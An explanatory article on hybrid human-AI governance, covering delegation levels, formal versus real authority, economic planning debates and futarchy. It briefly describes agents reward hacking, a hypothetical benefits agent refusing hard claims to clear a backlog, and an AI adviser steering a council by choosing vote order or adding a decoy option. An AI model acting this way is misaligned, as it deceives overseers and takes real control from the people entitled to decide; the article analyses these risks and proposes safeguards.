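# Hybrid human-AI governance: AI in collective decisions with humans keeping final authority

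## What is hybrid human-AI governance?

Hybrid human-AI governance means letting artificial intelligence advise on public decisions, or make some of them, while people keep final authority, meaning the recognised right to approve, change or cancel a decision. The AI's role can range from summarising a file for a caseworker to settling thousands of claims a day, with officials stepping in when somebody complains. The decisions can be as small as one household's benefit or as large as a national budget. The United Arab Emirates has already brought AI advisers into its cabinet.

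Supporters present hybrid governance as a gradual course between two larger programmes. Under full algorithmic planning, an algorithm would replace markets in allocating a society's resources, or politicians in setting its policy. The hope is for an economy without unsold goods and idle workers, and for policies based on evidence instead of the election calendar, though economists have argued for a century about whether such planning could work. Revolutionary change would replace a society's basic political or economic institutions at once. The aim is to stop the people who profit from the present order from managing its reform, and to leave no old institution that could undo the changes. Hybrid governance is more modest in scope, since parliaments, courts and ministries stay in place and AI takes on one task at a time. Supporters argue that a government that dislikes the result can take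 the task back.

Hybrid human-AI governance means governing with the help of AI, whereas "AI governance" usually refers to the rules that governments make for the companies that build AI. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) distinguish between governing *over* digital systems and governing *with* them. A state governs over digital systems when it regulates them, for instance by obliging a developer to report accidents. It governs with them when it uses them in its own work, as when a tax office lets software assess returns. The two overlap when a ministry runs its casework on a rented model, because the ministry then depends on the company that owns the model. Engin and colleagues also think that a government can fail either by automating fully, which leaves no route for human judgment, or by turning down a system that would clearly improve people's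 lives.

### Five levels of delegation

People can keep the final say under very different arrangements, and it helps to sort these by how much the AI does before a person has to act.

1. AI informs: it gathers or summarises material, and a person decides.
2. AI recommends: it proposes a decision, which takes effect only if a person adopts it.
3. AI decides unless a person vetoes: the decision takes effect if nobody stops it in time.
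4. AI decides and a person hears appeals: the decision takes effect at once, and a person looks at it if someone objects.
5. AI decides with no human recourse.

These levels simplify a ten-step scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) created for remotely operated underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Engineers still use the scale. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, list the lowest steps: the human does the entire task; the computer offers options; the computer offers options and suggests one; the computer selects an action and the human chooses whether to perform it. Further up, the computer acts unless the operator stops it, and at the top it acts and determines whether the operator hears about it.

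Near the top of that scale, the steps differ in what the computer tells its operator. That makes sense for a robot arm on the seabed, where nobody on the receiving end can object, but a benefit claimant can object to a decision. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, uses a different five-level scale from Simmler and Frischknecht, which keeps the engineers' emphasis on what the human is told. At its fourth level, a machine acts and then informs a human, as when a building's doors lock at a set hour and the system notifies the guards. Software that refuses a family's claim and then notifies an official who has no power to reopen it would fit that level. Under the levels used here, the same arrangement has no human recourse.

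A housing-benefit claim shows how much depends on the level. *Housing Benefit*, a guide for residents from the Norwegian municipality Stord kommune, describes the usual process. The municipality receives and verifies the application, and the processing uses data from the population register, the tax administration and the welfare agency. The state Housing Bank then makes the formal decision, and the applicant has three weeks to appeal. In an invented case, a tenant's employer has reported one month's pay twice, so her income appears to be over the limit.

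If the AI only informs, a caseworker reads the collected records and may well notice two identical payments, depending on how the records are displayed. A screen that shows only the yearly total hides the mistake, while one that shows everything may make it hard to find. The GSAW slides warn that an operator who gets all the information will be overwhelmed by it. If the AI recommends, the file arrives with "refuse, income too high" at the top. The caseworker has the same powers as before, but to help the tenant she must now disagree with the recommendation.

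With a veto, the refusal goes out on Friday unless someone in the office stops it, so the error can get through in a busy week. With appeals, the refusal goes out immediately, and the tenant has to understand the letter, spot the doubled month and write back in time. *How to appeal against a decision on housing allowance*, a guide from Husbanken (the Housing Bank), lists a rejection for excessive income among the decisions open to appeal. The municipality checks that the appeal is complete and sends it on to the bank. With no human recourse, the tenant gets the same letter but cannot appeal to anyone.

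The arrangements all involve the same software and the same mistake, but they differ in who has to notice it. Only the last falls outside hybrid governance, because nobody in it holds final authority, but an appeal that claimants cannot use in practice has much the same effect.

Agencies also mix levels within one service. NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, tells applicants that its system will sometimes deny an application, fully or partly, and sometimes alert a caseworker that the case needs attention. Applicants have the right to a caseworker's assessment, an explanation and an appeal. Two people who fill in the same form can therefore have their applications handled at different levels of delegation, so it makes little sense to assign one level to a whole agency, let alone a country.

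### Formal and real authority

The levels describe who has the right to decide, who may not be the one who controls the outcome. The standard account of this difference comes from an economics paper, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A minister who signs whatever her department puts in front of her has only formal authority. The paper's own examples include company boards that approve top executives' plans with little scrutiny, and a country's president, who actually controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

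The gap comes from information. In their model a superior (here, the minister) and a subordinate (the adviser) look for a project to carry out. The minister learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the adviser does so with probability *e*. A minister who is informed picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the adviser is informed, she approves the adviser's favourite, which is worth on average α*B* to her; α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the adviser's aims match hers. If neither knows enough, nothing happens. Writing *g*(*E*) for what it costs her to study the matter, her expected payoff is

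*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

Suppose a minister has time to master one file in ten, and her adviser masters 95 in 100. The adviser's choice then prevails in about 86% of cases (0.9 × 0.95) and the minister's in 10%, although she signs every decision.

An uninformed minister who overrules her adviser will probably pick something worse, so her best move is to approve the proposal. She also has less reason to study the proposal herself as the adviser gets better, because in the formula the benefit to her of studying a little more is proportional to 1 − α*e*. If α is 0.9, that factor is 0.55 with an adviser who is informed half the time and about 0.15 with one who is informed 95% of the time. If the adviser is an AI system that improves every few months, a ministry can lose real authority without any change in the law or anyone neglecting their duty.

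Whether this matters depends on α, which measures how closely the adviser's aims match the minister's. When they match closely, the minister loses little by signing. When they don't, Aghion and Tirole expect an overloaded superior to endorse many proposals that are bad for her. They list other conditions that shift control to subordinates, including urgent deadlines and oversight split between several ministries. The minister in their model knows α, but the buyer of an AI system may not know how closely the system's aims match their own.

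One reason for giving a human subordinate formal authority doesn't apply to software. Part of the original argument is that people show more initiative when the boss cannot overrule them, and software needs no such encouragement. Software also has no personal motives, such as promotion or an easier workload, but its objective function, the formula that defines a better outcome for an optimising system, can still diverge from the minister's aims. If the formula rewards closing claims quickly, α is low, even if nobody intended that. Engineers know that explicit objectives are hard to come by. The GSAW slides repeat the advice to find the best mix of human and automatic control as defined by explicit objectives, then remark that one would love to have such objectives, and governments have them even less often than engineers do.

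The model also shows that even the lowest level of delegation can shape the decision, because the party without the right to decide chooses which findings to pass on. If the summary of the tenant's file leaves out the two identical payments, whoever designed the summary has largely decided the claim.

### Four kinds of system

Public bodies use four kinds of software that are called AI, and a safeguard that works for one may be useless for another.

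Rule-based software applies conditions that people have written down, such as "if income exceeds the limit, refuse". Many computer scientists would not call it AI, but it is used for much of automated decision-making, in which software makes decisions about people with little or no human judgment in each case. An auditor can trace a refusal to the rule and the data behind it. However, a badly written rule produces errors in every case it covers.

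A statistical risk score is a number calculated from patterns in past cases, such as the likelihood that a claim contains an error. However carefully the score is programmed, some of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong, so it matters how many there are and what happens to them next. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses such a score to choose housing-benefit claims for review. In the pilot, two out of three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) used data from three years of real use and put the cost of unnecessary checks at about £4.4 million. Big Brother Watch is a campaign group with a position to argue, but the figures came from the department, and they are a reason not to judge a score by its pilot.

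Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. They can summarise a file, draft a letter or answer a question about the rules. They may also cite a regulation that does not exist, leave out the one fact that mattered, or give a different answer when a question is reworded. Their mistakes are as fluent as their correct answers, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart by the writing.

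AI agents use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and most are built around a language model. An agent could search the registers for the tenant's pay, write to the employer about the doubled month, correct the record and issue the decision. If it misreads something at the start, the error carries into every later step, and a letter is hard to recall once it has been sent. Agents can also meet a target without achieving its purpose. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a guide from an independent organisation that tests AI systems, describes how human reviewers check test runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets credit without doing the task properly. An agent in a benefits office might similarly clear a backlog by refusing every claim that is hard to verify.

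Agents have also changed more than other kinds of AI system. Their progress is usually measured by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the coding and optimisation tasks, and they are getting better at work that is hard to score. The growth rate is more certain than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human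 times and found that the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Performance also varies by task. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding jobs on the software that runs trained models.

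This does not mean that an agent can do 27 hours of a civil servant's work. METR stresses in its guide that the tasks are self-contained and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the job. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and are not scored automatically. A 50% success rate would also be unacceptable in a benefits office.

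The figures do matter for real authority, though. An official can redo a ten-minute calculation, but can't so easily redo work that would take a specialist most of a week. Some long work is still easy to check, as code with good tests may be, but a draft budget is not.

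## Could an algorithm plan a whole economy?

If an algorithm could work out what an economy should produce, there would be little reason to limit AI to an advisory role. There is a serious case that it could. Markets respond only to wants that people can pay for, and prices often leave out harm to third parties, such as smoke from a factory. A plan could take both into account. Large companies also plan already, moving goods between thousands of shops without auctioning them internally. Marxist economists have written admiringly about Walmart and Amazon for this reason, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an April 2026 essay that argues against central planning. Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese retail company Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that the planned economy would grow, because with enough data people might find the market's invisible hand.

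### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument in 1920. Suppose a state owns every steel mill, quarry and railway, and an engineer must choose between steel and stone for a bridge. A private builder would compare prices, but the state's engineer has no real prices to compare because nobody buys or sells the mills and quarries. Counting tonnes doesn't help, because steel and stone have different alternative uses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, summarise the claim that without private ownership of the means of production, genuine market prices for capital goods cannot form, so a central planner cannot allocate those goods efficiently.

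The Polish economist Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s and 1940s that a planning board could set prices. In Lange's scheme, the board announces prices, and the managers of state firms treat them as given. The board then raises the prices of goods in shortage and lowers the prices of goods in surplus. Lange later decided that computers made this trial and error unnecessary. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", as the Cosmos Institute notes, and expected a computer to solve the equations in under a second.

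Friedrich Hayek had already attacked the assumption that the board would have the right equations to solve. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that the relevant facts never exist in one place. They are scattered among people who know that a lorry is returning half empty, or that a warehouse has spare stock to cover an interruption in supply. Prices let people act on such facts without anyone having to collect them. The economist Daron Acemoglu repeats Hayek's example of tin in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and everyone who uses it starts to economise without needing to know why it became scarce.

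People often treat Mises's and Hayek's objections to central planning as one argument, which makes it hard to tell what AI would change. A *Financial Times* piece imagined a super-AI with access to every transaction our devices record and concluded that it "would surely bury Hayek". Saifedean Ammous, an economist in Mises's tradition, replied that the obstacle was the absence of property rights, not a lack of knowledge. He argues in *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (Property and Freedom Society, 2026) that profit and loss are meaningful only when an actual owner bears them. If he is right, no amount of data would enable an AI to plan a whole economy.

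Two governments hoped that computers would save central planning. In 1962, the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a nationwide network, known as OGAS, to help allocate resources. The project worried the US government so much that the CIA set up a task force. The Cosmos Institute estimates that OGAS would have cost more than a trillion of today's dollars, and the Soviet authorities refused to fund it. Chile's socialist government began Cybersyn in 1971, using telex machines to connect state-run factories with the capital, but the military coup of 1973 ended the project.

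Neither project was much of a test, because OGAS never ran and Cybersyn had only about two years in a country in crisis. The Cosmos Institute thinks the Soviet rejection of OGAS shows that even the Soviets had lost faith in planning, but the government may also have rejected it because of its trillion-dollar cost. Actual Soviet planning was much less ambitious. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post based on books about the period, describes planners balancing supplies and needs by hand, and a researcher who complained of spending 90% of his time cleaning data and only 10% on modelling.

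### A plan for a bakery and a laundry

Linear programming made Lange's hope look practical. This branch of mathematics finds the best use of limited resources when every relationship is linear, so that doubling the inputs doubles the output.

Imagine a town with 100 hours of labour and 60 sacks of flour. A batch of bread takes one hour and one sack, and a load of laundry takes one hour. The planner decides that a batch of bread is worth 3 and a load of laundry is worth 2. If *x* is the number of batches and *y* the number of loads, the planner has to

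maximise 3*x* + 2*y*, with *x* + *y* ≤ 100 (labour), *x* ≤ 60 (flour), and neither *x* nor *y* below zero.

On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided shape. Because all the lines are straight, at least one corner is always as good as any other plan, so we only need to compare the corners. The last column uses a different objective, *x* + 2*y*, in which bread is worth only 1.

| Bread (*x*) | Laundry (*y*) | Value at 3*x* + 2*y* | Value at *x* + 2*y* |
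|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 180 | 60 |
| 60 | 40 | **260** | 140 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | **200** |

With the original objective, the town should bake 60 batches and wash 40 loads. The calculation also shows what more resources would be worth. An extra hour of labour allows one more load of laundry, so it is worth 2. An extra sack of flour allows one more batch, worth 3, but the baker's hour has to come from the laundry, which loses a load worth 2, so the sack is worth 1. Economists call these values shadow prices. At those prices, the town's 100 hours and 60 sacks are worth 260 in total, the same as the plan's output.

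This is the planners' best answer to Mises. The flour in the example has a price even though nobody owns or sells it, and an engineer could use prices like this to choose between steel and stone. Ammous could still object that nobody loses money if the price is wrong.

But the shadow prices depend on the weights 3 and 2. If the planner switches to *x* + 2*y*, the best plan is no bread and 100 loads of laundry, and an extra sack of flour is worth nothing, even though the town, its workers and its ovens are the same as before. The computation can't settle which objective is right, because somebody has to choose one before it starts.

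Small differences in value can matter too. If laundry is worth 2, the plan includes 60 batches of bread when bread is worth 2.1 and none when it is worth 1.9. A sensible planner would require that the town have some bread, but that is another judgment about what people need.

The planner also has to get the other numbers from people such as the baker. If the baker hides ten sacks for a bad week, the computer will plan 50 batches and 50 loads, worth 250, and report that this is the best the town can do. If the baker says a batch takes 1.6 hours, hoping for an easier month, bread is no longer worth the labour it takes and the plan closes the bakery. Solving the programme faster would not reveal either lie.

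### How much computing would it take?

Real economies have millions of products, and critics of planning long objected that the calculation was too big to do. Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that computers had answered this objection. Their method starts with the goods that people are to receive and works backwards to the inputs, the inputs of those inputs, and so on. Most products use only a small number of others directly, so a table showing which products go into which is mostly empty. With ten million products and 100 direct inputs each, the table has about a billion filled entries. A computer can go through them in seconds, and a few dozen passes bring it close to the answer. Shoppers would guide the plan by spending credits earned through work, and planners would make more of whatever sold well.

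That procedure finds a plan that adds up, with enough steel for the lorries and enough lorries for the bread. Finding the *best* plan is much harder. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, estimates how much harder. Commercial software at the time could solve a problem with 12 or 13 million variables in minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it took one second. But the work grows roughly with the 3.5th power of the number of variables, so a problem a thousand times larger would take about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years. A plan for a whole economy quickly reaches billions of variables, because even bread needs a separate variable for each town and month.

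A computer a million times faster would cut the time needed to solve Shalizi's problem from a thousand years to about eight hours. A planner could also settle for a good enough plan, since real markets don't find the perfect one either. The size of the problem was a strong objection to planning in 1962 and a decent one in 2012, but it gets weaker as computers improve.

The mathematics also improved in November 2026. The standard tool for linear programmes is the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented after the US Air Force asked him to help allocate resources. It moves from corner to corner, as in the table. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) quotes the mathematician Sophie Huiberts on the method's speed: "It has always run fast, and nobody’s seen it not be fast". But mathematicians lacked a particular kind of guarantee about the worst case.

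Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains what was missing. Since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, mathematicians had known how to solve linear programmes in "weakly polynomial" time. The limit on the number of steps then depends on the number of variables and constraints, but also on how many digits it takes to write the data down. If the town weighs its flour to the gram instead of counting sacks, the method may need more steps, although the town's problem is hardly any different. In a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. (Each step still takes longer when the numbers are longer.)

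Whether such an algorithm existed was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of great open problems in mathematics. The problem was still open in February 2026, when *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) described one possible route to an algorithm. OpenAI released an algorithm on 24 November (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's paper comes with key claims in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

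For a planner, this means that very precise data can no longer multiply the number of steps in the worst case. Shalizi's worry about the number of goods remains. A polynomial guarantee can also involve a high power, so the new algorithm may not be faster in practice than existing software, which already runs fast. Theoretical guarantees in this field often differ from practical performance. On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, ruling out a polynomial guarantee for the textbook simplex method. The smallest example in the proof has 10 to the power of 10<sup>19</sup> dimensions. Huiberts considers the result's practical relevance limited, partly because real simplex software uses tricks that the textbook version lacks.

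Neither result helps with the 3 and the 2, or with the hidden flour. Economies also often break the straight-line rule. For example, a half-built railway bridge can't carry any trains.

### Can AI learn what the shopkeeper knows?

No improvement in calculation can answer Hayek's objection, because the objection is about the inputs. But AI might weaken it by collecting knowledge that used to stay in people's heads. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue this using a model of who should own what.

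In one version, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager decides how much effort to put into, for example, learning the neighbourhood's tastes, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. Her incentive depends on the share of the proceeds she can expect to bargain for. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party according to what it adds, on average, to the groups it could join. This rule gives a weight of 1/3 to what a manager's effort adds when everyone works together, 1/6 to what it adds when she works only with headquarters, and 1/2 to what it adds when she works on her own.

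Suppose a little more effort adds *m* when she and headquarters run only her café. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, and the same effort adds λ*m*, where λ is at least 1. But she then has no café of her own to fall back on. If she owns her café, she gets no coordination bonus in that group but could earn a fraction *a* of *m* alone. The term for everyone working together is the same in both cases, so central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

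λ/6 > 1/6 + *a*/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3*a*.

Headquarters always has more incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so under this condition centralisation produces more overall. If a manager could achieve a fifth of the result alone, coordination has to raise the return on her effort by more than 60%.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge to the model, in the form of knowledge that only the manager can hold and without which her ovens are useless. Headquarters now gains nothing extra from owning the ovens, while losing them still weakens the manager's incentive, so local ownership is always better. If AI can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, the first condition applies again, and centralisation may be better.

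Hitzig and Brynjolfsson think this is already happening. Companies have digitised old records, and AI systems extract working habits from transcripts and sensor data and find patterns that no person could have listed. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts in Bentonville can now work that out from sales data. AI also lets headquarters handle far more information than human managers could. Their model predicts bigger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. In workshop slides (2025), they point to rising concentration in retail, finance and utilities. That fits their prediction, but concentration can rise for many reasons unrelated to AI.

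Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, reverses the example. A franchise's headquarters also has tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, whereas much of what a local manager does is already in the franchise manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge easy to copy, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with the leap from a model of firms to conclusions about command economies. That leap is large, because a planner who ran the whole economy would have no independent prices to check the plan against. Walmart plans internally, but it can make that check because it pays market prices for trucks and competes with other shops.

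The Cosmos Institute argues that AI cannot absorb local knowledge. Its example is a bank manager who meets a business owner about extending a loan and senses that something is wrong, but could not list the cues she reacted to. One could train a model on video and audio of such meetings, but somebody would have to decide what to record, and might include the transcript and the outcome of the loan but not the handshake. The data would therefore reflect the judgment of whoever chose them, and the model could not detect what they had left out.

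The Cosmos Institute concedes that driving was once a standard example of knowledge nobody could write down, and that cars now drive themselves. It replies that reading people is different in kind, and that AI falters in complicated social games. Those are risky grounds for claiming a permanent limit. A reader commenting on the essay asked how long AI companies would need to master a good test of social reasoning if somebody made one. The point about choosing the data is stronger, because even a more capable model can't use information about a handshake that nobody recorded.

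The Institute also argues that some knowledge does not exist until somebody takes a risk. In 1979 Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People discovered they wanted one only after it existed. More data on what consumers said they wanted would have supported the wrong decision.

The Walkman is an odd example of the value of dispersed decisions, since Morita got it made by overruling everyone below him at Sony. A planning board could also make a few thousand players and see whether they sell. But if Sony had turned Morita down, another company could have tried the idea, while under a single plan a rejected inventor has nowhere else to go. To give such ideas a chance, a planner would need to fund projects that its own forecasts rated as bad, and an algorithm that maximises a stated objective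 would do so only if somebody had written experimentation into that objective.

Some AI developers agree with Hayek. Thinking Machines, an AI company, wrote that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", and that centralised intelligence faces the same problem, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the blogger DBx (2026). Thinking Machines sells AI and may have commercial reasons for preferring many systems to one. Still, greater centralisation is much easier to achieve than total planning. The reader who doubted the Institute on social reasoning accepted that a totally planned economy was unlikely, but found no reason in the essay why an economy could not become far more centralised than today's.

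### Who would control the plan?

A planner that knew everything could still do terrible things. In his Project Syndicate column, Acemoglu recalls the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible from the region, so the famine was not a failure to compute the right allocation. Better data and faster computers would have helped Stalin pursue whatever objective he chose.

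Acemoglu thinks that keeping information and power dispersed may now require regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually opposed. A few companies develop the leading AI models, and he fears that a large share of humanity could get its information from the same model.

Some socialists accept that a single objective is the problem. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* examines a proposal by Aaron Benanav, who criticises capitalism for maximising profit and Soviet-style socialism for maximising output. He wants an economy that keeps ecological limits, good work, free time and care as separate goals. Democratically governed investment boards would distribute "points" that firms could spend only on production. A public statistical system, the Data Matrix, would show the consequences of each choice, such as how many homes the country could build if it also shortened the working week. In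 the bakery example, such a system would display both plans, and the townspeople would choose between them.

That is a much better arrangement than letting a programmer pick the 3 and the 2, but the Ideas Letter essay objects that Benanav assumes people first decide what they value and then direct technology accordingly. People often find out what they value by using AI. Nobody voted on whether talking to chatbots should become part of ordinary life, and people are working out what it means for teaching or authorship as they go. A board that fixed the criteria in advance might get a system that met them all and still felt, in the essay's phrase, "designed over our heads".

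The essay favors many experiments that communities could change or abandon. For example, a city could run its own models for schools and clinics under rules set by residents, or archivists could build models for endangered languages. The essay presents these as examples rather than a finished alternative, and they leave open who would decide how much steel or electricity each experiment gets. Although the essay is socialist, it is close to Hayek in arguing that nobody can write down the right objective beforehand, because people discover part of it by trying things.

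### What applies to partial delegation

Suppose a city keeps its council, its budget and the market economy around it, and asks an AI system only to divide a home-care budget between nurses' visits and help with housework. The calculation is manageable, because a few thousand clients make a small linear programme. Mises's objection is also much weaker for costs, since the city can look up what a nurse or a van costs. The objection still applies to the value of the results. Clients don't buy the visits at a market price, so somebody must decide how many hours of housework are worth one visit from a nurse. Public services had this difficulty long before AI, but a person dividing the budget could leave the answer vague, while an optimising system needs a number.

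Hayek's objection applies almost unchanged. A nurse may notice that a client who says she is fine has stopped cooking. If the form has no box for that, the system will treat the client as fine. If forms decide who gets help, nurses will also learn which answers bring more help. Letting the nurse change the plan would allow it to reflect what she noticed, as long as she has time to do so.

When cities run their care differently, they can discover what works and copy it from one another. The more of them rent the same system with the same default weights, the less variety they have to learn from, even though every council remains free to decide. This is a smaller-scale version of Acemoglu's worry about a single model.

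The question of who picks the weights applies here too. In some designs for hybrid governance, people set the goals and AI chooses only the means, which at least makes the choice of weights visible. The council would still have to revisit that choice, because the system's measures may change what people think good care is. After a few years of reports that count visits, people may consider a rushed ten-minute visit a success.

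## How could officials and AI divide the work of governing?

Suppose a city has 1,000 home-care clients and must divide next year's budget among nurses' visits, help with housework, and cash for relatives who provide care. The city must also decide when people will step in. Officials can get an AI's advice and then choose, or they can set the goal first and let AI look for the best way to reach it. The council can also give AI one bounded task under written standards and check the results.

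### AI advises and officials decide

In the most cautious design, an officer asks the AI what would happen under several ways of dividing the money. The AI collects the records, estimates the costs and hospital admissions under each option, and writes up the results. The officer checks them and passes them to the councillors, who amend the plan, vote on it, and answer to residents for the outcome. The design is level 1 if the AI only supplies estimates and level 2 if it recommends a plan.

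Engin and colleagues support this kind of partnership, which they call human-machine complementarity. They argue that governing includes answering for one's decisions, so some decisions need an answerable human however capable the software becomes. Their case for keeping people in charge does not assume that machines have poor judgment, which they treat as an open question. They also think that turning evidence into policy takes a sense of timing and audience that nobody can write down as a procedure. This second argument is weaker, since AI may learn timing as it has learned other things nobody wrote down.

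In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that experts in power might serve themselves and would soon stop being the people who know most, and that giving them an official advisory role causes similar problems. An AI adviser has no career to protect, but its supplier wants to keep the contract, and a council may keep using a familiar system long after better ones appear. To make advisers compete, the council could test several on past budgets, whose results it already knows, and replace the one it uses whenever another does better.

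Accurate advice is not enough, though, because an adviser can also steer a council by arranging its votes.

### How the order of votes can pick the winner

The council has three blocs of equal size. The first ranks the nurses' visits first, the housework second and the cash third. The second ranks the housework first, the cash second and the nurses' visits third. The last ranks the cash first, the nurses' visits second and the housework third. The council votes on two options, then votes between the winner and the remaining one.

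Two of the three blocs prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so each option loses to another, and the option left out of the first vote can then face one it beats.

| First vote | Its winner | Final vote | Result if blocs vote sincerely | Result if blocs think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | **A** | C |
| A against B | A | A against C | **C** | B |
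| A against C | C | C against B | **B** | A |

An AI adviser can steer the council toward more nurses' visits just by suggesting that it "first settle the choice between housework and cash", even if every estimate in its report is correct and people cast every vote.

Councillors who see the trick can vote tactically, but the adviser can still secure any result by choosing a different order. When B meets C first, the bloc that ranks A last can see that B would go on to lose to A, so it votes for C instead, and C wins both rounds. Each order still produces a different winner, as the last column shows.

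Such circles may be rare. If each bloc ranked the options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations would form a circle, or about 6%. But the chance rises with the number of options, and the adviser often writes the list. If the council were choosing only between A and B, A would win. An adviser that prefers B can add C to the list and have the council vote between C and A first. C beats A, B then beats C, and the council ends up with B because of an option it rejected. The adviser has to know the councillors' rankings to do this, but an AI that summarises their letters and speeches could make a good guess.

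One remedy is to consult a rival adviser. The bloc that wanted cash could ask a second AI to check the procedure, and that AI would quickly find that taking the votes in a different order changes the winner. This works only if the two AIs are independent, which they may not be if both run on the same model. Even an honest rival can't identify the right order, because no option would beat both of the others in a majority vote.

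Open menus, which let any councillor add an option, help when the adviser has left out a good one, but they also let any councillor play the trick with C. A better method is to close the list at an announced time, have all councillors rank all the options at the same time, and publish the result of every pairing. Three options make three pairings and ten make 45, which a computer can easily tally. The council would then see the circle and know that it had to bargain or draw lots. It should choose its tie-breaking rule before anyone has seen the rankings, because otherwise whoever proposes the rule would gain the power the adviser used to have.

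### People choose the goal and AI searches for the means

If advisers can steer a council by influencing its choice of means, perhaps people should vote only on the goal. Hanson's futarchy is the best-known plan for this. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) works through three scenarios and thirty-three design issues, but the basic procedure is short.

Elected representatives define a measure of welfare, such as GDP adjusted for factors like health, leisure and inequality, which officials will calculate after the fact. When somebody proposes a policy, two betting markets open. In one, people bet on what welfare will be if the policy passes, and in the other, on what it will be if the policy doesn't pass. If the first market's estimate is clearly higher, the policy becomes law. The organisers refund all bets in the market whose condition did not come true, and settle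 the others once they know the actual welfare figure.

The city's measure might be the percentage of clients still living safely at home after a year. If bettors expect 74 percent with more visits from nurses and 70 percent without, the city adds the visits. A bettor who bought at 74 loses money if the actual figure is 72.

The traders in Hanson's original design are people, but the rule works the same way if AI systems place the bets. Voters control the measure but cannot veto individual policies, so for each policy the design is close to level 5. A council that wanted to keep final authority over policies too would need to add a veto, which would make the design level 3.

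The case for betting is that people who know little either keep quiet or lose their money. Hanson cites racetrack odds that improve on the experts' forecasts, orange-juice futures that improve on government weather forecasts, and a market at Hewlett-Packard that consistently beat the company's own forecasts of printer sales. In all of these cases, however, the bets did not determine what happened.

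That difference is behind the main objection. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025) argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these markets estimate what welfare will be in the cases where a policy passes, rather than the policy's effect on welfare. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar for heads, and refund bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a bettor should pay more for B, because she wins if it always lands heads, and if news arrives that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back.

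Bets on an untested care service could be overpriced for the same reason. Bettors can pay as if the service will succeed because they expect the city to drop it and refund them if bad news comes in.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices go wrong in such cases, but says the bias appears when people learn something after setting a price and before deciding. He would let insiders trade and would announce each decision just before making it, so that no news can arrive in between. If nobody knows when the decision will come, "wait" can be one of the options. An actual trial of the coin bet gives him some support. Bettors did price B far above A at first, but the closing prices were right after the organisers revealed what B was.

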